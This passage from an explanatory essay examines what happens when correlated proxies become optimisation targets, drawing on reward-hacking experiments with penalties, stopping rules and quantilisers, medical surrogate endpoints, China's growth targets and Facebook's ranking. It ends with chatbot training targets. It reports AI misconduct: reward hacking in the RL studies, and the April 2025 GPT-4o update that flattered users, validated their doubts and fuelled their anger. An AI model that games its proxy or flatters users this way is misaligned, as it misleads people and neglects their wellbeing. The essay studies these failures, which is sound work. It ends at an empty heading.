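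The usual Kullback–Leibler penalty on actions also improved the language model, to 16.81, but less reliably. When another AI model compared the replies with those of the base policy, one of the five runs with this penalty won only 12% of the time, whereas every run with the chi-squared penalty won at least 52%. The Kullback–Leibler penalty on actions barely improved results in the pandemic simulation, and in the diabetes simulation the result was slightly worse than the base policy's.

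The table reports the best penalty strength for each simulation, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well would have little need for a proxy. The choice of strength also matters. In the traffic simulation, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a true reward of −54.35 (in thousands), almost as bad as with no penalty.

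Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their settings according to the guarantee, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. They trained policies to maximise the guaranteed gain directly. They also included a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy rewards it for standing at a sprinkler where all the tomatoes look watered. Their base policies differed from those in the earlier experiments, so individual numbers in the two tables can't be compared directly.

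| Simulation | True reward, base policy | True reward after training | Guaranteed gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −750 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −11.01 | −63 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −79.7 | −48.2 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 8.24 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.32 | −0.1 |

The true reward rose in all five simulations, but the guaranteed gain was negative each time, so the formula didn't guarantee any improvement. Keeping the base policy would have guaranteed a gain of zero, so a perfect optimiser of the guarantee would never have ended below zero. The training evidently fell well short of the optimum, probably in part because the researchers had to estimate the divergence with a neural network.

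The guarantee was still useful for comparing policies. In four of the simulations, Liu and colleagues repeated the training with nine assumed correlations, from 0.1 to 0.9. Only 13 of the 36 resulting policies earned more true reward than the base policy, so a cautious method can still lead to reward hacking if the assumed correlation is wrong. But in each simulation, the policy with the highest guarantee was one of the 13. Four simulations are too few to show that choosing a policy this way will always work.

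A designer can also estimate the correlation by measuring the true reward in a sample of situations. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval. With 100 situations and an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. Using 0.72 cuts the guaranteed gain at $k = 1$ from 0.29 to about 0.12. This method can't be used for latent wellbeing, because latent wellbeing can't be measured directly.

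### When to stop

A simpler precaution is to optimise the proxy for a while and then stop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows why this is appealing. The researchers trained language models against a reward model and scored the results with a "gold standard" one. The gold-standard score first rose and then fell as training went on. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the fall was less pronounced when the reward model was larger or was trained on more data.

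Later researchers tried to avoid the fall by combining several reward models, hoping they wouldn't all make the same mistakes. When Liu and colleagues tested such an ensemble, it raised the true reward of their language model from 15.97 to 16.12, less than half the improvement from their own method.

Karwowski and colleagues worked out when an optimiser should stop pursuing a proxy. They represent each policy as a point in a space with many dimensions, based on how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction in that space, and the angle between the true reward and the proxy measures how much they differ. At first, the optimiser can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle is less than 90 degrees. Eventually it reaches the edge of the region of possible policies, since no policy can take an action more than 100% of the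 time. It then has to follow the edge, and this new direction may lower the true reward even though it still raises the proxy.

If $\theta$ is the largest angle that the designer considers possible, the rule is to stop when:

$$\frac{\text{rise in the proxy}}{\text{change in behaviour}} \;<\; \sin\theta \times \text{the steepest possible rise}$$

If the angle is 37 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.8 and a sine of 0.6, the designer would stop once each unit of change in behaviour raised the proxy by less than 60% of what a unit of change in the best direction could. So a designer can recognise the danger from diminishing returns in the proxy, without seeing the true reward.

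In the experiments with small artificial decision problems described earlier, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the allowed angle would start to fall, although most of the others would still be rising. Without the rule, the true reward fell in only 19.3% of the experiments, so stopping early often lost reward without preventing a fall. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may offer no protection.

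### Quantilisers

Laidlaw and colleagues list Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* (2016) among the alternatives to their method. A maximiser picks the action with the highest proxy score. A quantiliser ranks the actions that the base policy might take and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top 10%. A ministry could do something similar by listing the economic policies that comparable countries have tried, keeping the 10% with the best growth records, and choosing one of those at random. With a 10% cutoff, no action is more than ten times as likely as it was under the base policy. The quantiliser can therefore cause at most ten times as much harm on average as the base policy, whatever the harm is and however badly the proxy measures it.

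Liu and colleagues' formula also applies to a quantiliser, which has a divergence of $1/f - 1$ when it chooses from the top fraction $f$. With a bell-curve proxy and a correlation of 0.8, choosing from the top 16% raises the average proxy by 1.53 standard deviations and guarantees a true gain of at least 0.18. Shifting every case up by the same 1.53 would guarantee only that any true loss is at most 0.36. The quantiliser does better because it makes extremely high scores only about six times more common, whereas the shift makes them hundreds or thousands of times more common. But a quantiliser that chooses from roughly the top 11% or less no longer guarantees a gain.

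A quantiliser's safety depends on its base policy. Ten times the average harm is acceptable if that policy draws from a list of ordinary tax reforms, but not if an action on the list could start a war.

### The price of caution

All these methods limit harm by keeping new behaviour close to the old, so they also limit the benefits of doing something new. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic and diabetes simulations, the penalised policies achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward brought. In the pandemic simulation, they achieved only 11%. The base policy there imitated a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments had used, and the best policy was presumably unlike most of them.

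The formula can't guarantee an improvement that depends on a situation the base policy never reaches, because it allows for the possibility that any unfamiliar situation could be disastrous. It can also miss improvements that involve only familiar situations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are cases in which a policy made up entirely of familiar behaviour would improve both the proxy and the true reward, but their version of the formula guarantees no improvement for any such policy.

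An optimiser can go further by taking a small step, measuring the correlation again under the new behaviour, and treating that behaviour as the new base policy. Karwowski and colleagues suggest a similar method, in which an optimiser collects more information about the true reward when uncertainty about that reward starts to matter. With a bell curve and a correlation that stays at 0.8, five steps of 0.77 standard deviations guarantee a total gain of about 1.7, while a single step of the same total length guarantees no gain.

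This works only if someone can measure the target again after each step. A chatbot's developers can collect new human ratings within days, although the ratings are themselves a proxy. A country whose incomes grow by 2% a year would reach the 11% calculated above in a little over five years, long before national surveys could show whether growth had made people happier.

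## What happened when correlated measures were made targets

Medicine has tested more directly than any other field whether targeting a measure that correlates with a good outcome improves that outcome. Researchers can change the measure in half of a group of patients, leave it alone in the other half, and compare deaths, which they can count rather than estimate from a questionnaire. Governments and companies have also targeted correlated measures, but usually for everyone at once, which makes the effects harder to identify.

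### Suppressing extra heartbeats

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and its electrical system. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains why doctors began treating these beats. The extra beats make the heart pump less blood, and they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that kills within minutes. Survivors with frequent extra beats also died more often than other survivors. Doctors therefore had a correlation and a plausible mechanism, and by the 1980s they also had several drugs that could suppress the beats.

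The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to check whether the drugs saved lives. Its researchers enrolled people who had had a heart attack six days to two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They first tried the drugs on each patient, and randomised only those whose extra beats a drug could suppress. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were compared with a placebo, but this comparison ended early, after patients had been followed for an average of ten months. By then, 63 of 755 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, *Final Report CAST Study*, 1991).

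| Cause of death | On the drugs | On placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs had moved the proxy, since the researchers had chosen patients whose extra beats they suppressed. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a third drug also suppressed patients' extra beats, but a follow-up trial stopped early because more patients died on it.

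The assumption that suppressing extra heartbeats would prevent deaths was wrong, and CAST's results fit two explanations. Extra beats may be mainly a sign of a badly damaged heart, in which case removing them leaves the damage where it was. Or they may do some harm, but less than the drugs, which can set off more dangerous rhythms. Either way, the patients with few extra beats in the original correlation had few because their hearts were in better condition, not because they were taking flecainide.

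The trial's result also comes from a particular group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts that CAST justified the warning against giving flecainide to patients with a past heart attack and a weakened heart. But it objects that doctors then applied the result to people with thickened heart muscle or stable coronary disease, whom the trial had not studied.

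### Good and bad cholesterol

Doctors use two measures of cholesterol in the blood, HDL ("good") and LDL ("bad"), as proxies for heart disease risk. In long-running American studies, each extra milligram of HDL cholesterol per decilitre of blood was associated with a 2% to 3% lower risk of coronary heart disease. Higher LDL cholesterol was associated with a higher risk. On this evidence, raising HDL looked about as promising as lowering LDL.

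In the ILLUMINATE trial, which Philip Barter and colleagues reported in 2007, 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease took a statin, and a random half of them also took the drug torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 25%. Yet 93 patients in that group died, compared with 59 of the patients not given torcetrapib, and major events such as heart attacks and strokes were 25% more common.

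Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so someone who believed in HDL could reasonably blame the drug and keep HDL as a proxy. Later trials weakened that defence. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about a third and evacetrapib more than doubled it, but neither reduced heart attacks or strokes. Anacetrapib reduced coronary events by 9%, but it also lowered LDL by enough to explain the benefit.

Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. Parents pass on gene variants more or less at random, so a variant that raises HDL cholesterol provides a natural experiment, rather like the Swedish lottery. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant whose carriers have about 5.5 milligrams more HDL cholesterol per decilitre than other people. Based on the usual correlation, carriers should have had 13% fewer heart attacks, but they had about as many as everyone else.

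LDL did much better under the same tests. Statins lower it by slowing the production of cholesterol in the liver. In 2010, an international collaboration pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants and found that each reduction in LDL of 1 millimole per litre (about 39 milligrams per decilitre) cut major cardiovascular events by roughly a fifth. Ezetimibe lowers LDL by blocking the absorption of cholesterol in the gut, and evolocumab by helping the liver clear LDL from the blood. Both reduced events when added to a statin. Variants in several genes lower LDL from birth, and people who carry them also tend to have less heart disease.

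The variety of ways these drugs lower LDL matters more than the number of patients. Statins could have some unknown benefit unrelated to cholesterol, but ezetimibe and evolocumab would be unlikely to share it, whereas all three lower LDL. In a 2016 analysis of 49 trials, Michael Silverman and colleagues found that the benefit per unit of LDL reduction was about the same for statins (23%) as for other treatments that work by clearing LDL from the blood (25%).

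The relation has also held at LDL levels far below those of most adults, at least for a few years of treatment. In the main evolocumab trial, the drug lowered typical LDL levels from 92 to 30 milligrams per decilitre, and patients still benefited. Lowering everyone's LDL also doesn't reduce the benefit to each person, because one person's arteries don't get worse when another's improve.

Even LDL isn't safe to lower by every means. In a Women's Health Initiative trial of 16,608 postmenopausal women, a combination of oestrogen and progestin lowered LDL and raised HDL, but the women who took it had more coronary heart disease than those on placebo. Evacetrapib lowered measured LDL by about 30% but did not reduce cardiovascular events, perhaps because it reduced the amount of cholesterol in the particles more than the number of particles. Searching all possible drugs for the one that lowers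 LDL most could therefore still lead to a harmful one.

### What qualifies a surrogate

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because it changes sooner. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what such a measurement must do for a trial of the surrogate to be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome. Writing $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate, $T$ for the outcome and $f$ for a probability distribution, the criteria are:

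$$
\begin{aligned}
f(S \mid Z) &\neq f(S) && \text{the treatment changes the surrogate}\\
f(T \mid Z) &\neq f(T) && \text{the treatment changes the outcome}\\
f(T \mid S) &\neq f(T) && \text{the surrogate predicts the outcome}\\
f(T \mid S, Z) &= f(T \mid S) && \text{given the surrogate, the treatment adds nothing}
\end{aligned}
$$

An observational correlation supports only the third line. The last line requires more, that two patients with the same reading face the same risk whether they got it from a drug or by luck. If that had held in CAST, patients whose drugs reduced their extra beats would have died less often. They died more often, so it can't have held.

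The criteria are hard to use in practice. Checking them takes a trial that measures the real outcome, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary. The last criterion also involves comparing patients who ended up with the same reading, and randomisation doesn't make those patients alike. If a drug lowers very ill people's readings to the level healthier people already had, it will look harmful at that reading even if it has no other effect. A surrogate that meets the criteria for one drug also may not meet them for another.

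In 2007 Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia named the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and better values of the surrogate go with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Tyler VanderWeele explained that this can happen when the treatment does harm by another path, as torcetrapib probably did, or when a confounder produced the correlation between surrogate and outcome.

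The last way VanderWeele gives for the paradox to arise is less obvious, because it involves neither a side effect nor a confounder. Suppose a reform raises the incomes of 60 fairly comfortable people by one step on the log scale and lowers those of 40 poorer people by one step. Higher income makes everyone happier, but each step makes a bigger difference to the poor.

| | Change in income per person | Happiness per step | Total change in happiness |
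|---|---|---|---|
| 60 comfortable people | +1 step | 0.1 points | +6 points |
| 40 poorer people | −1 step | 0.5 points | −20 points |
| All 100 people | +0.2 steps on average | | −14 points |

Average log income rises and total happiness falls, even though getting richer made no one less happy. A randomised trial showing that money makes people happier would not have revealed this risk to the reformers.

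Because of these problems, statisticians now prefer to compare whole treatments. They collect many trials, measure how far each treatment moved the surrogate and how far it moved the outcome, and fit a line:

$$\text{effect on outcome}_i = \alpha + \beta \times \text{effect on surrogate}_i$$

For a good surrogate, the points lie close to the line and $\alpha$ is near zero, so a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate doesn't change the outcome either. LDL does well on this test among treatments that clear it from the blood, but HDL fails. Easterlin and O'Connor's test of the Easterlin paradox has the same form, with countries in place of trials and growth in place of the surrogate, except that nobody assigned the growth rates.

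A proxy should stand in for an outcome only after people have deliberately changed the proxy in several unrelated ways and found that the outcome moved with it each time. Even then, it should be used only to judge methods similar to those they tried. By this standard, income has fair support as a proxy for an individual's life satisfaction, since lottery prizes and most cash transfers have raised both, but national income has almost no support.

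### China's growth targets

For decades, the Chinese government has rewarded officials for economic growth, a proxy for wellbeing. *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) found that between 1979 and 1995 provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted, and less likely to lose their posts, when their provinces' economies did well. *China's Local Political Turnover in the Twenty-First Century* (Luo and Qin, 2021) found a similar link between promotion and economic performance among city leaders from 2000 to 2018.

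Growth targets get higher at each lower level of government. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Taming Cycles*, give the example of a central government that aims for 6% growth. A province may announce 7%, partly to be safe and partly to push its cities, and a city may announce 8%. Local governments also raise their targets quickly in booms and lower them slowly in slumps.

Before 2008 China's growth targets put little strain on anyone, because national growth usually beat its target by more than 2 percentage points. Growth slowed in the 2010s and stayed within about half a point of the target until the pandemic. Chang and colleagues estimate that for each percentage point of shortfall, provinces trying to catch up raised infrastructure investment by about 0.4% of GDP, and cities took on extra debt worth 0.76% of GDP. SCCEI's *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a summary from a Stanford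 research centre, puts the average city's accumulated shortfall between 2011 and 2019 at 18.4 points. At 0.76% of GDP per point, that implies extra debt of about 14% of GDP.

Chang and colleagues then checked whether GDP growth still correlated with the measures it had correlated with before. The table shows how much each measure rose with GDP growth across provinces or cities. The first two rows are in percentage points per point of growth, and the last is in standard deviations.

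| | 2002–2008 | 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth of listed firms | 1.77 | −0.07 |
| Growth in retail sales | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Productivity | 0.16 | 0.04 |

This looks like Goodhart's law, and SCCEI's summary presents it that way. The figures are slopes, so unlike correlations, they would not shrink just because provinces' growth rates had become more alike. But they are imprecise. Judging by the published *t*-statistics, chance could easily explain the fall for retail sales and productivity, but not for firms' revenue. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, commenting on the paper, called the reversal for firms striking but warned that causation was hard to prove.

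Career incentives existed in both periods, so they alone can't explain why the proxy deteriorated in the second. Chang and colleagues point to slower growth, which made the targets harder to meet, and to easier borrowing. Until 2008 the central government strictly limited local debt. During the financial crisis it let local governments borrow through special companies, and building something with borrowed money became the quickest way to meet a growth target. In *The Mandarin Model of Growth*, Song and Xiong (2024) use an economic model to estimate that career incentives produced half of China's extraordinary growth before 2008, and argue that the same incentives led to overborrowing once the limits loosened. If they are right, the proxy held up under optimisation for as long as the government restricted borrowing, the easiest way to game it.

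However, the pursuit of growth did damage well before 2008. Jia (2025), in *Pollution for promotion*, studied provincial governors from 1993 to 2010 who gained connections with key officials in Beijing, and found that pollution in their provinces rose on both satellite and official measurements. A recent case shows how this can happen when officials pursue GDP, which includes chemical output but doesn't subtract the harm from polluted air. Xinhua's *Sacrificing environment for economic growth, official draws scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Communist Party's disciplinary body accused a former county leader of bringing heavily polluting chemical plants into an industrial park and pressing the environmental authorities to be lenient with plants that broke pollution limits.

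### Growth that exists only on paper

Officials can also meet a growth target by reporting false figures. China's provinces compile their own GDP figures, and after the mid-2000s these added up to about 5% more than the national total. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) traced the gap to industrial output and investment. The national statistics office corrects for such exaggeration, but Chen and colleagues concluded from tax records that its corrections had been too small since 2008. They put growth between 2010 and 2016 about 1.8 percentage points below the official rate.

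Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP with countries' night-time brightness seen from space, which governments can't easily fake. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. The estimates suggest that autocracies overstate growth by about 35%. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title, true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. The method works only if light and true output are related in the same way under both kinds of government. In support of this, Martinez found that the gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate. In an interview, the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he says the inflated figures are concentrated in public investment and government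 consumption. Trade figures, which other countries can check, look sound.

Some of the faking takes effort. In *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?*, Wei (2026) describes how the city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan. The city charged state-owned companies for 15 plots of land that it had originally given them for free, booked the payments as revenue, and then returned the money as compensation for land. One plot went through such transactions 18 times.

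Chang and colleagues doubt that false reporting alone could have kept growth so smooth for so long, and the debts and construction projects they count are real. But local governments could easily have both built too much and exaggerated. Exaggeration harms wellbeing mainly by misleading people who rely on the figures, while building an unnecessary airport uses up money that could have paid for something else.

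### Life satisfaction in China since 1990

*Growth and Happiness in China, 1990-2015* (Easterlin, Wang and Wang) compares China's economic growth with how satisfied people said they were. Average life satisfaction in the World Values Survey was 7.29 on a 1–10 scale in 1990. It fell to a low point between 2000 and 2005, and had recovered only to 6.85 by 2012. Three other series that reach back to the 1990s show the same dip. GDP per person grew more than fivefold over the quarter century. Judging by the differences in life satisfaction between rich and poor countries, that growth should have raised the average by between 0.6 points and a full point or more.

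Overstated growth can't account for the mismatch. If China had overstated its growth by Martinez's 35% throughout, the true rise would be about 3.3-fold instead of fivefold, which should still have made people more satisfied. By 2012 nearly every urban household had a washing machine and a colour television.

Easterlin and colleagues blame the dip on the job losses and the broken safety net described earlier. In little more than a decade, 50 million of the 78 million workers in state-owned enterprises lost their jobs, along with their pensions, health care and often housing. In 2002, 48% of people called the economy bad, compared with 6% in 2014, when growth was slower but more people had work. The poor suffered most. According to Mongabay's *Massive economic growth does little for happiness in China* (2012), the share reporting high life satisfaction fell from 65% to 42% in the lowest income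 group and rose from 68% to 71% in the highest. The pattern resembles the reform with 60 comfortable people and 40 poorer ones.

The World Values Survey provides only five readings, and the unemployment figures are rough. People may also have started using the scale more strictly as the country grew richer, though that would not easily explain why scores fell among those who gained least. Still, the other possible causes fit the timing less well. Income inequality and coal consumption, a stand-in for pollution, kept rising after 2005, when satisfaction was recovering.

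The evidence is mixed on whether pursuing growth made Chinese people less satisfied. The layoffs were part of a policy of closing or selling small, unproductive state firms and moving resources to large ones, and the policy sped up growth. But satisfaction fell and recovered in much the same way in the formerly communist countries of Europe, where output collapsed. Losing jobs and benefits seems to have been enough to make people less satisfied, whether or not the economy grew. The heavy borrowing to meet growth targets can't have caused the decline, because most of the borrowing came after 2010, when satisfaction was already rising again.

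So in China, higher average income failed to raise everyone's wellbeing, but this doesn't refute the assumption that more income makes a person more satisfied. In February 2026 the Communist Party began a campaign to judge officials by improvements in people's wellbeing, including those not immediately visible. This is closer to the real goal, but someone will still have to measure those improvements, and local officials will have as much reason as before to report favourable numbers.

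### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in users' feeds, citing research on wellbeing as a reason. A month earlier, two of its researchers, David Ginsberg and Moira Burke, had published a review of the evidence. They wrote that people who mostly scrolled and read tended to feel worse, while those who exchanged messages and comments with friends tended to feel better. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would now favour "meaningful social interactions", and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

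In one experiment, students told to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood by the end of the day than students told to post or to talk to friends. But the strongest evidence for a benefit was correlational. Burke and Robert Kraut had followed 1,910 Facebook users and found that wellbeing improved among those who received more personal messages and comments from close friends, but not among those who received more likes or had more contact with acquaintances.

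To act on this, Facebook needed a number. In September 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from internal documents, how the company had calculated it:

| What a user does | Points |
|---|---|
| Likes a post | 1 |
| Reacts with an emoji, or reshares without adding text | 5 |
| Writes a significant comment or message, or reshares with text | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the two people were, so the measure partly reflected the research. But it could not distinguish kind comments from hostile ones. Before the adjustment, four long comments in a quarrel earned a post 120 points, more than it would have earned from 100 likes by contented readers. The comments in Burke and Kraut's data were usually friendly and came from friends, but a system that ranks posts by the comments they attract will also promote arguments.

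Publishers and politicians soon noticed the change. According to the *Journal*, Facebook's researchers wrote that it was having unhealthy side effects on political and news content, and that false, toxic and violent material was especially common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards attacks because these now spread further. One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from half to 80%. This is adversarial Goodhart, since the new formula gave the parties a reason to change what they posted.

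The documents also suggest that wellbeing was not the only motive. The company was worried that comments and original posts had been declining in 2017. Its data scientists later proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared many times, a change meant to make interactions better. Facebook removed the boost for political and health content, but an internal memo said that Zuckerberg would not extend the change more widely if it materially reduced the company's measure of meaningful social interactions.

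Facebook replied that people exploit any method of optimisation, which is why it employs staff to look for abuse, and that political division in the United States had been growing for decades before social media. Both points are fair. The company also repaired parts of the formula, cutting the weight of the angry emoji to zero in 2020 after its researchers had linked it to misinformation and toxic posts. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before.

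The leaked documents are much stronger evidence about what people posted and saw than about how they felt. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares users' wellbeing with and without the 2018 change. Hunt Allcott and colleagues instead paid people to stop using Facebook. In a study published in 2020, four weeks away raised subjective wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger study published in 2025, six weeks away before the 2020 election improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. These effects are small, and they reflect everything about Facebook, not only the ranking.

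Experiments on feed ranking have mostly measured political effects. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of Facebook users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the site, and their political attitudes hardly changed. They saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. On X, formerly Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) found that the engagement-based feed showed people more angry and divisive political posts than a chronological feed did, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down the feeds of X users for ten days in 2024. Those users reported less anger and sadness, and felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

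The experiments make it plausible that a feed ranked by reactions makes some people feel a little worse than a calmer one would. They don't show that Facebook's users were worse off in 2019 than in 2017. The research behind the change may even have been right, since a note from a close friend could do as much good as Burke and Kraut's data suggest. The fifth assumption clearly failed, because the relation between comments and friendly contact didn't survive once a ranking system selected for comments and publishers competed to attract them. Facebook could have tested that assumption beforehand by ranking a random sample of users' feeds by the new measure for a few months, leaving the rest alone, and asking both groups how they felt.

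## Choosing training targets for AI systems

Developers who train a chatbot face much the same choice as Facebook did in 2018, but they shape what the system writes as well as what people see. They can reward replies that users approve of, replies that keep people talking, work that someone would pay for, or replies associated with higher scores on a measure of wellbeing. There is some reason to expect each of these to correlate with wellbeing. For some of these targets, researchers have run trials that show what happens when a system gets better at meeting them.

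### User approval

Users' approval is a good guide when they can check an answer on the spot. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether it works. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept this but argue that personal advice is different. The reply someone wants to hear is often not the one that will help them, and the difference may take weeks to show.

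In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after finishing the release.

In its account of the episode, OpenAI doesn't blame the ratings alone. The update combined several changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It hasn't said how much weight each signal had, but a made-up example shows how reasonable signals can combine badly:

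| | Primary signal | User ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Frank reply | 7 | 5 |
| Flattering reply | 6 | 9 |

If user ratings have a weight of $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering reply scores higher when:

$$6(1-w) + 9w > 7(1-w) + 5w, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 0.2$$

Training reinforces the frank reply when the weight is 15% but the flattering one when it is 25%, so a developer could reverse what the model learns by raising the weight slightly.

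OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured flattery. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the users' response was positive. It had judged that response by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which are similar to the signal it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on these measures.

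In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised in May 2025 to test for flattery before each release, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

The evidence on what has changed since is mixed. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared advice from chatbots with popular advice on Reddit, and GPT-4o beat the later GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where the newer model apparently flattered less. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots still tended to go along with users, even those who described harmful or illegal behaviour. Studies like these take months to publish, so they don't settle how the newest models behave. Developers also face pressure from both sides,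 as Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold.

Many people prefer flattery even when they can compare it with alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The flattering one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say its advice was the most objective.

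### Whether people benefit from AI they like or follow

In a longer trial, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 1,364 Americans to discuss personal topics every other day for three weeks with one of the same three kinds of chatbot, or to use no chatbot. People with the flattering version felt more understood by it, and better after their conversations, than people with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

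Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that is effortlessly understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. If so, the lower social satisfaction people reported may mean that they enjoyed their friends' company less, or only that they rated it more strictly. The researchers had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

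In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled a chatbot's friendliness more precisely by training a *steering vector*, a pattern they could add to the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user, or subtract to make it colder. The relationship-seeking model would, for example, joke, express feelings and show interest. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

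At the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the lead was only 4 points. The table shows other differences between the warm and cold versions:

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
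| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (95% range −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 SD higher (95% range −0.02 to 0.10) |

People became more attached to the warm versions without becoming measurably healthier. Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more over time while liking it less. They estimate that the warm versions produced one extra such case for every 23 users.

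Developers who trained a chatbot on first impressions would end up with a warmth setting of about 0.5. Ratings were highest there, and people disliked stronger warmth. Attachment and the desire for future companionship also peaked at about 0.5, so optimising for approval here would lead to the most attachment well before warmth reached its extreme. Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 at 0.28, and find that models had become warmer since 2023.

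The trial compared chatbots with each other, so it can't show whether using one is better than using none. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation, but the researchers did not randomly split people between this group and the main one.

Following a chatbot's advice is a different sign of approval from liking it, but people may follow advice that doesn't improve their wellbeing. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The wellbeing of those who had discussed a problem was no better than the control group's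 by then, and it had been slightly worse immediately after the conversation.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 units on a combined wellbeing score. In the control group, people who followed the advice also improved more, by 0.17. As Luettgau and colleagues point out, people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

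The trial is too small to settle whether following the advice helped. Discussing a problem raised the share who followed advice by 16 percentage points. Even if following it caused the whole 0.11-unit difference, average wellbeing would have risen by about 0.02 units (0.16 × 0.11). The estimated change in average wellbeing was −0.02, with a range from −0.07 to 0.04, which includes that small benefit. But a developer would also gain little by optimising this proxy. If everyone followed the advice instead of three-quarters of people, average wellbeing would rise by at most 0.03 units, and a chatbot could get everyone to follow its advice by suggesting only things that are easy to do.

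### Time spent

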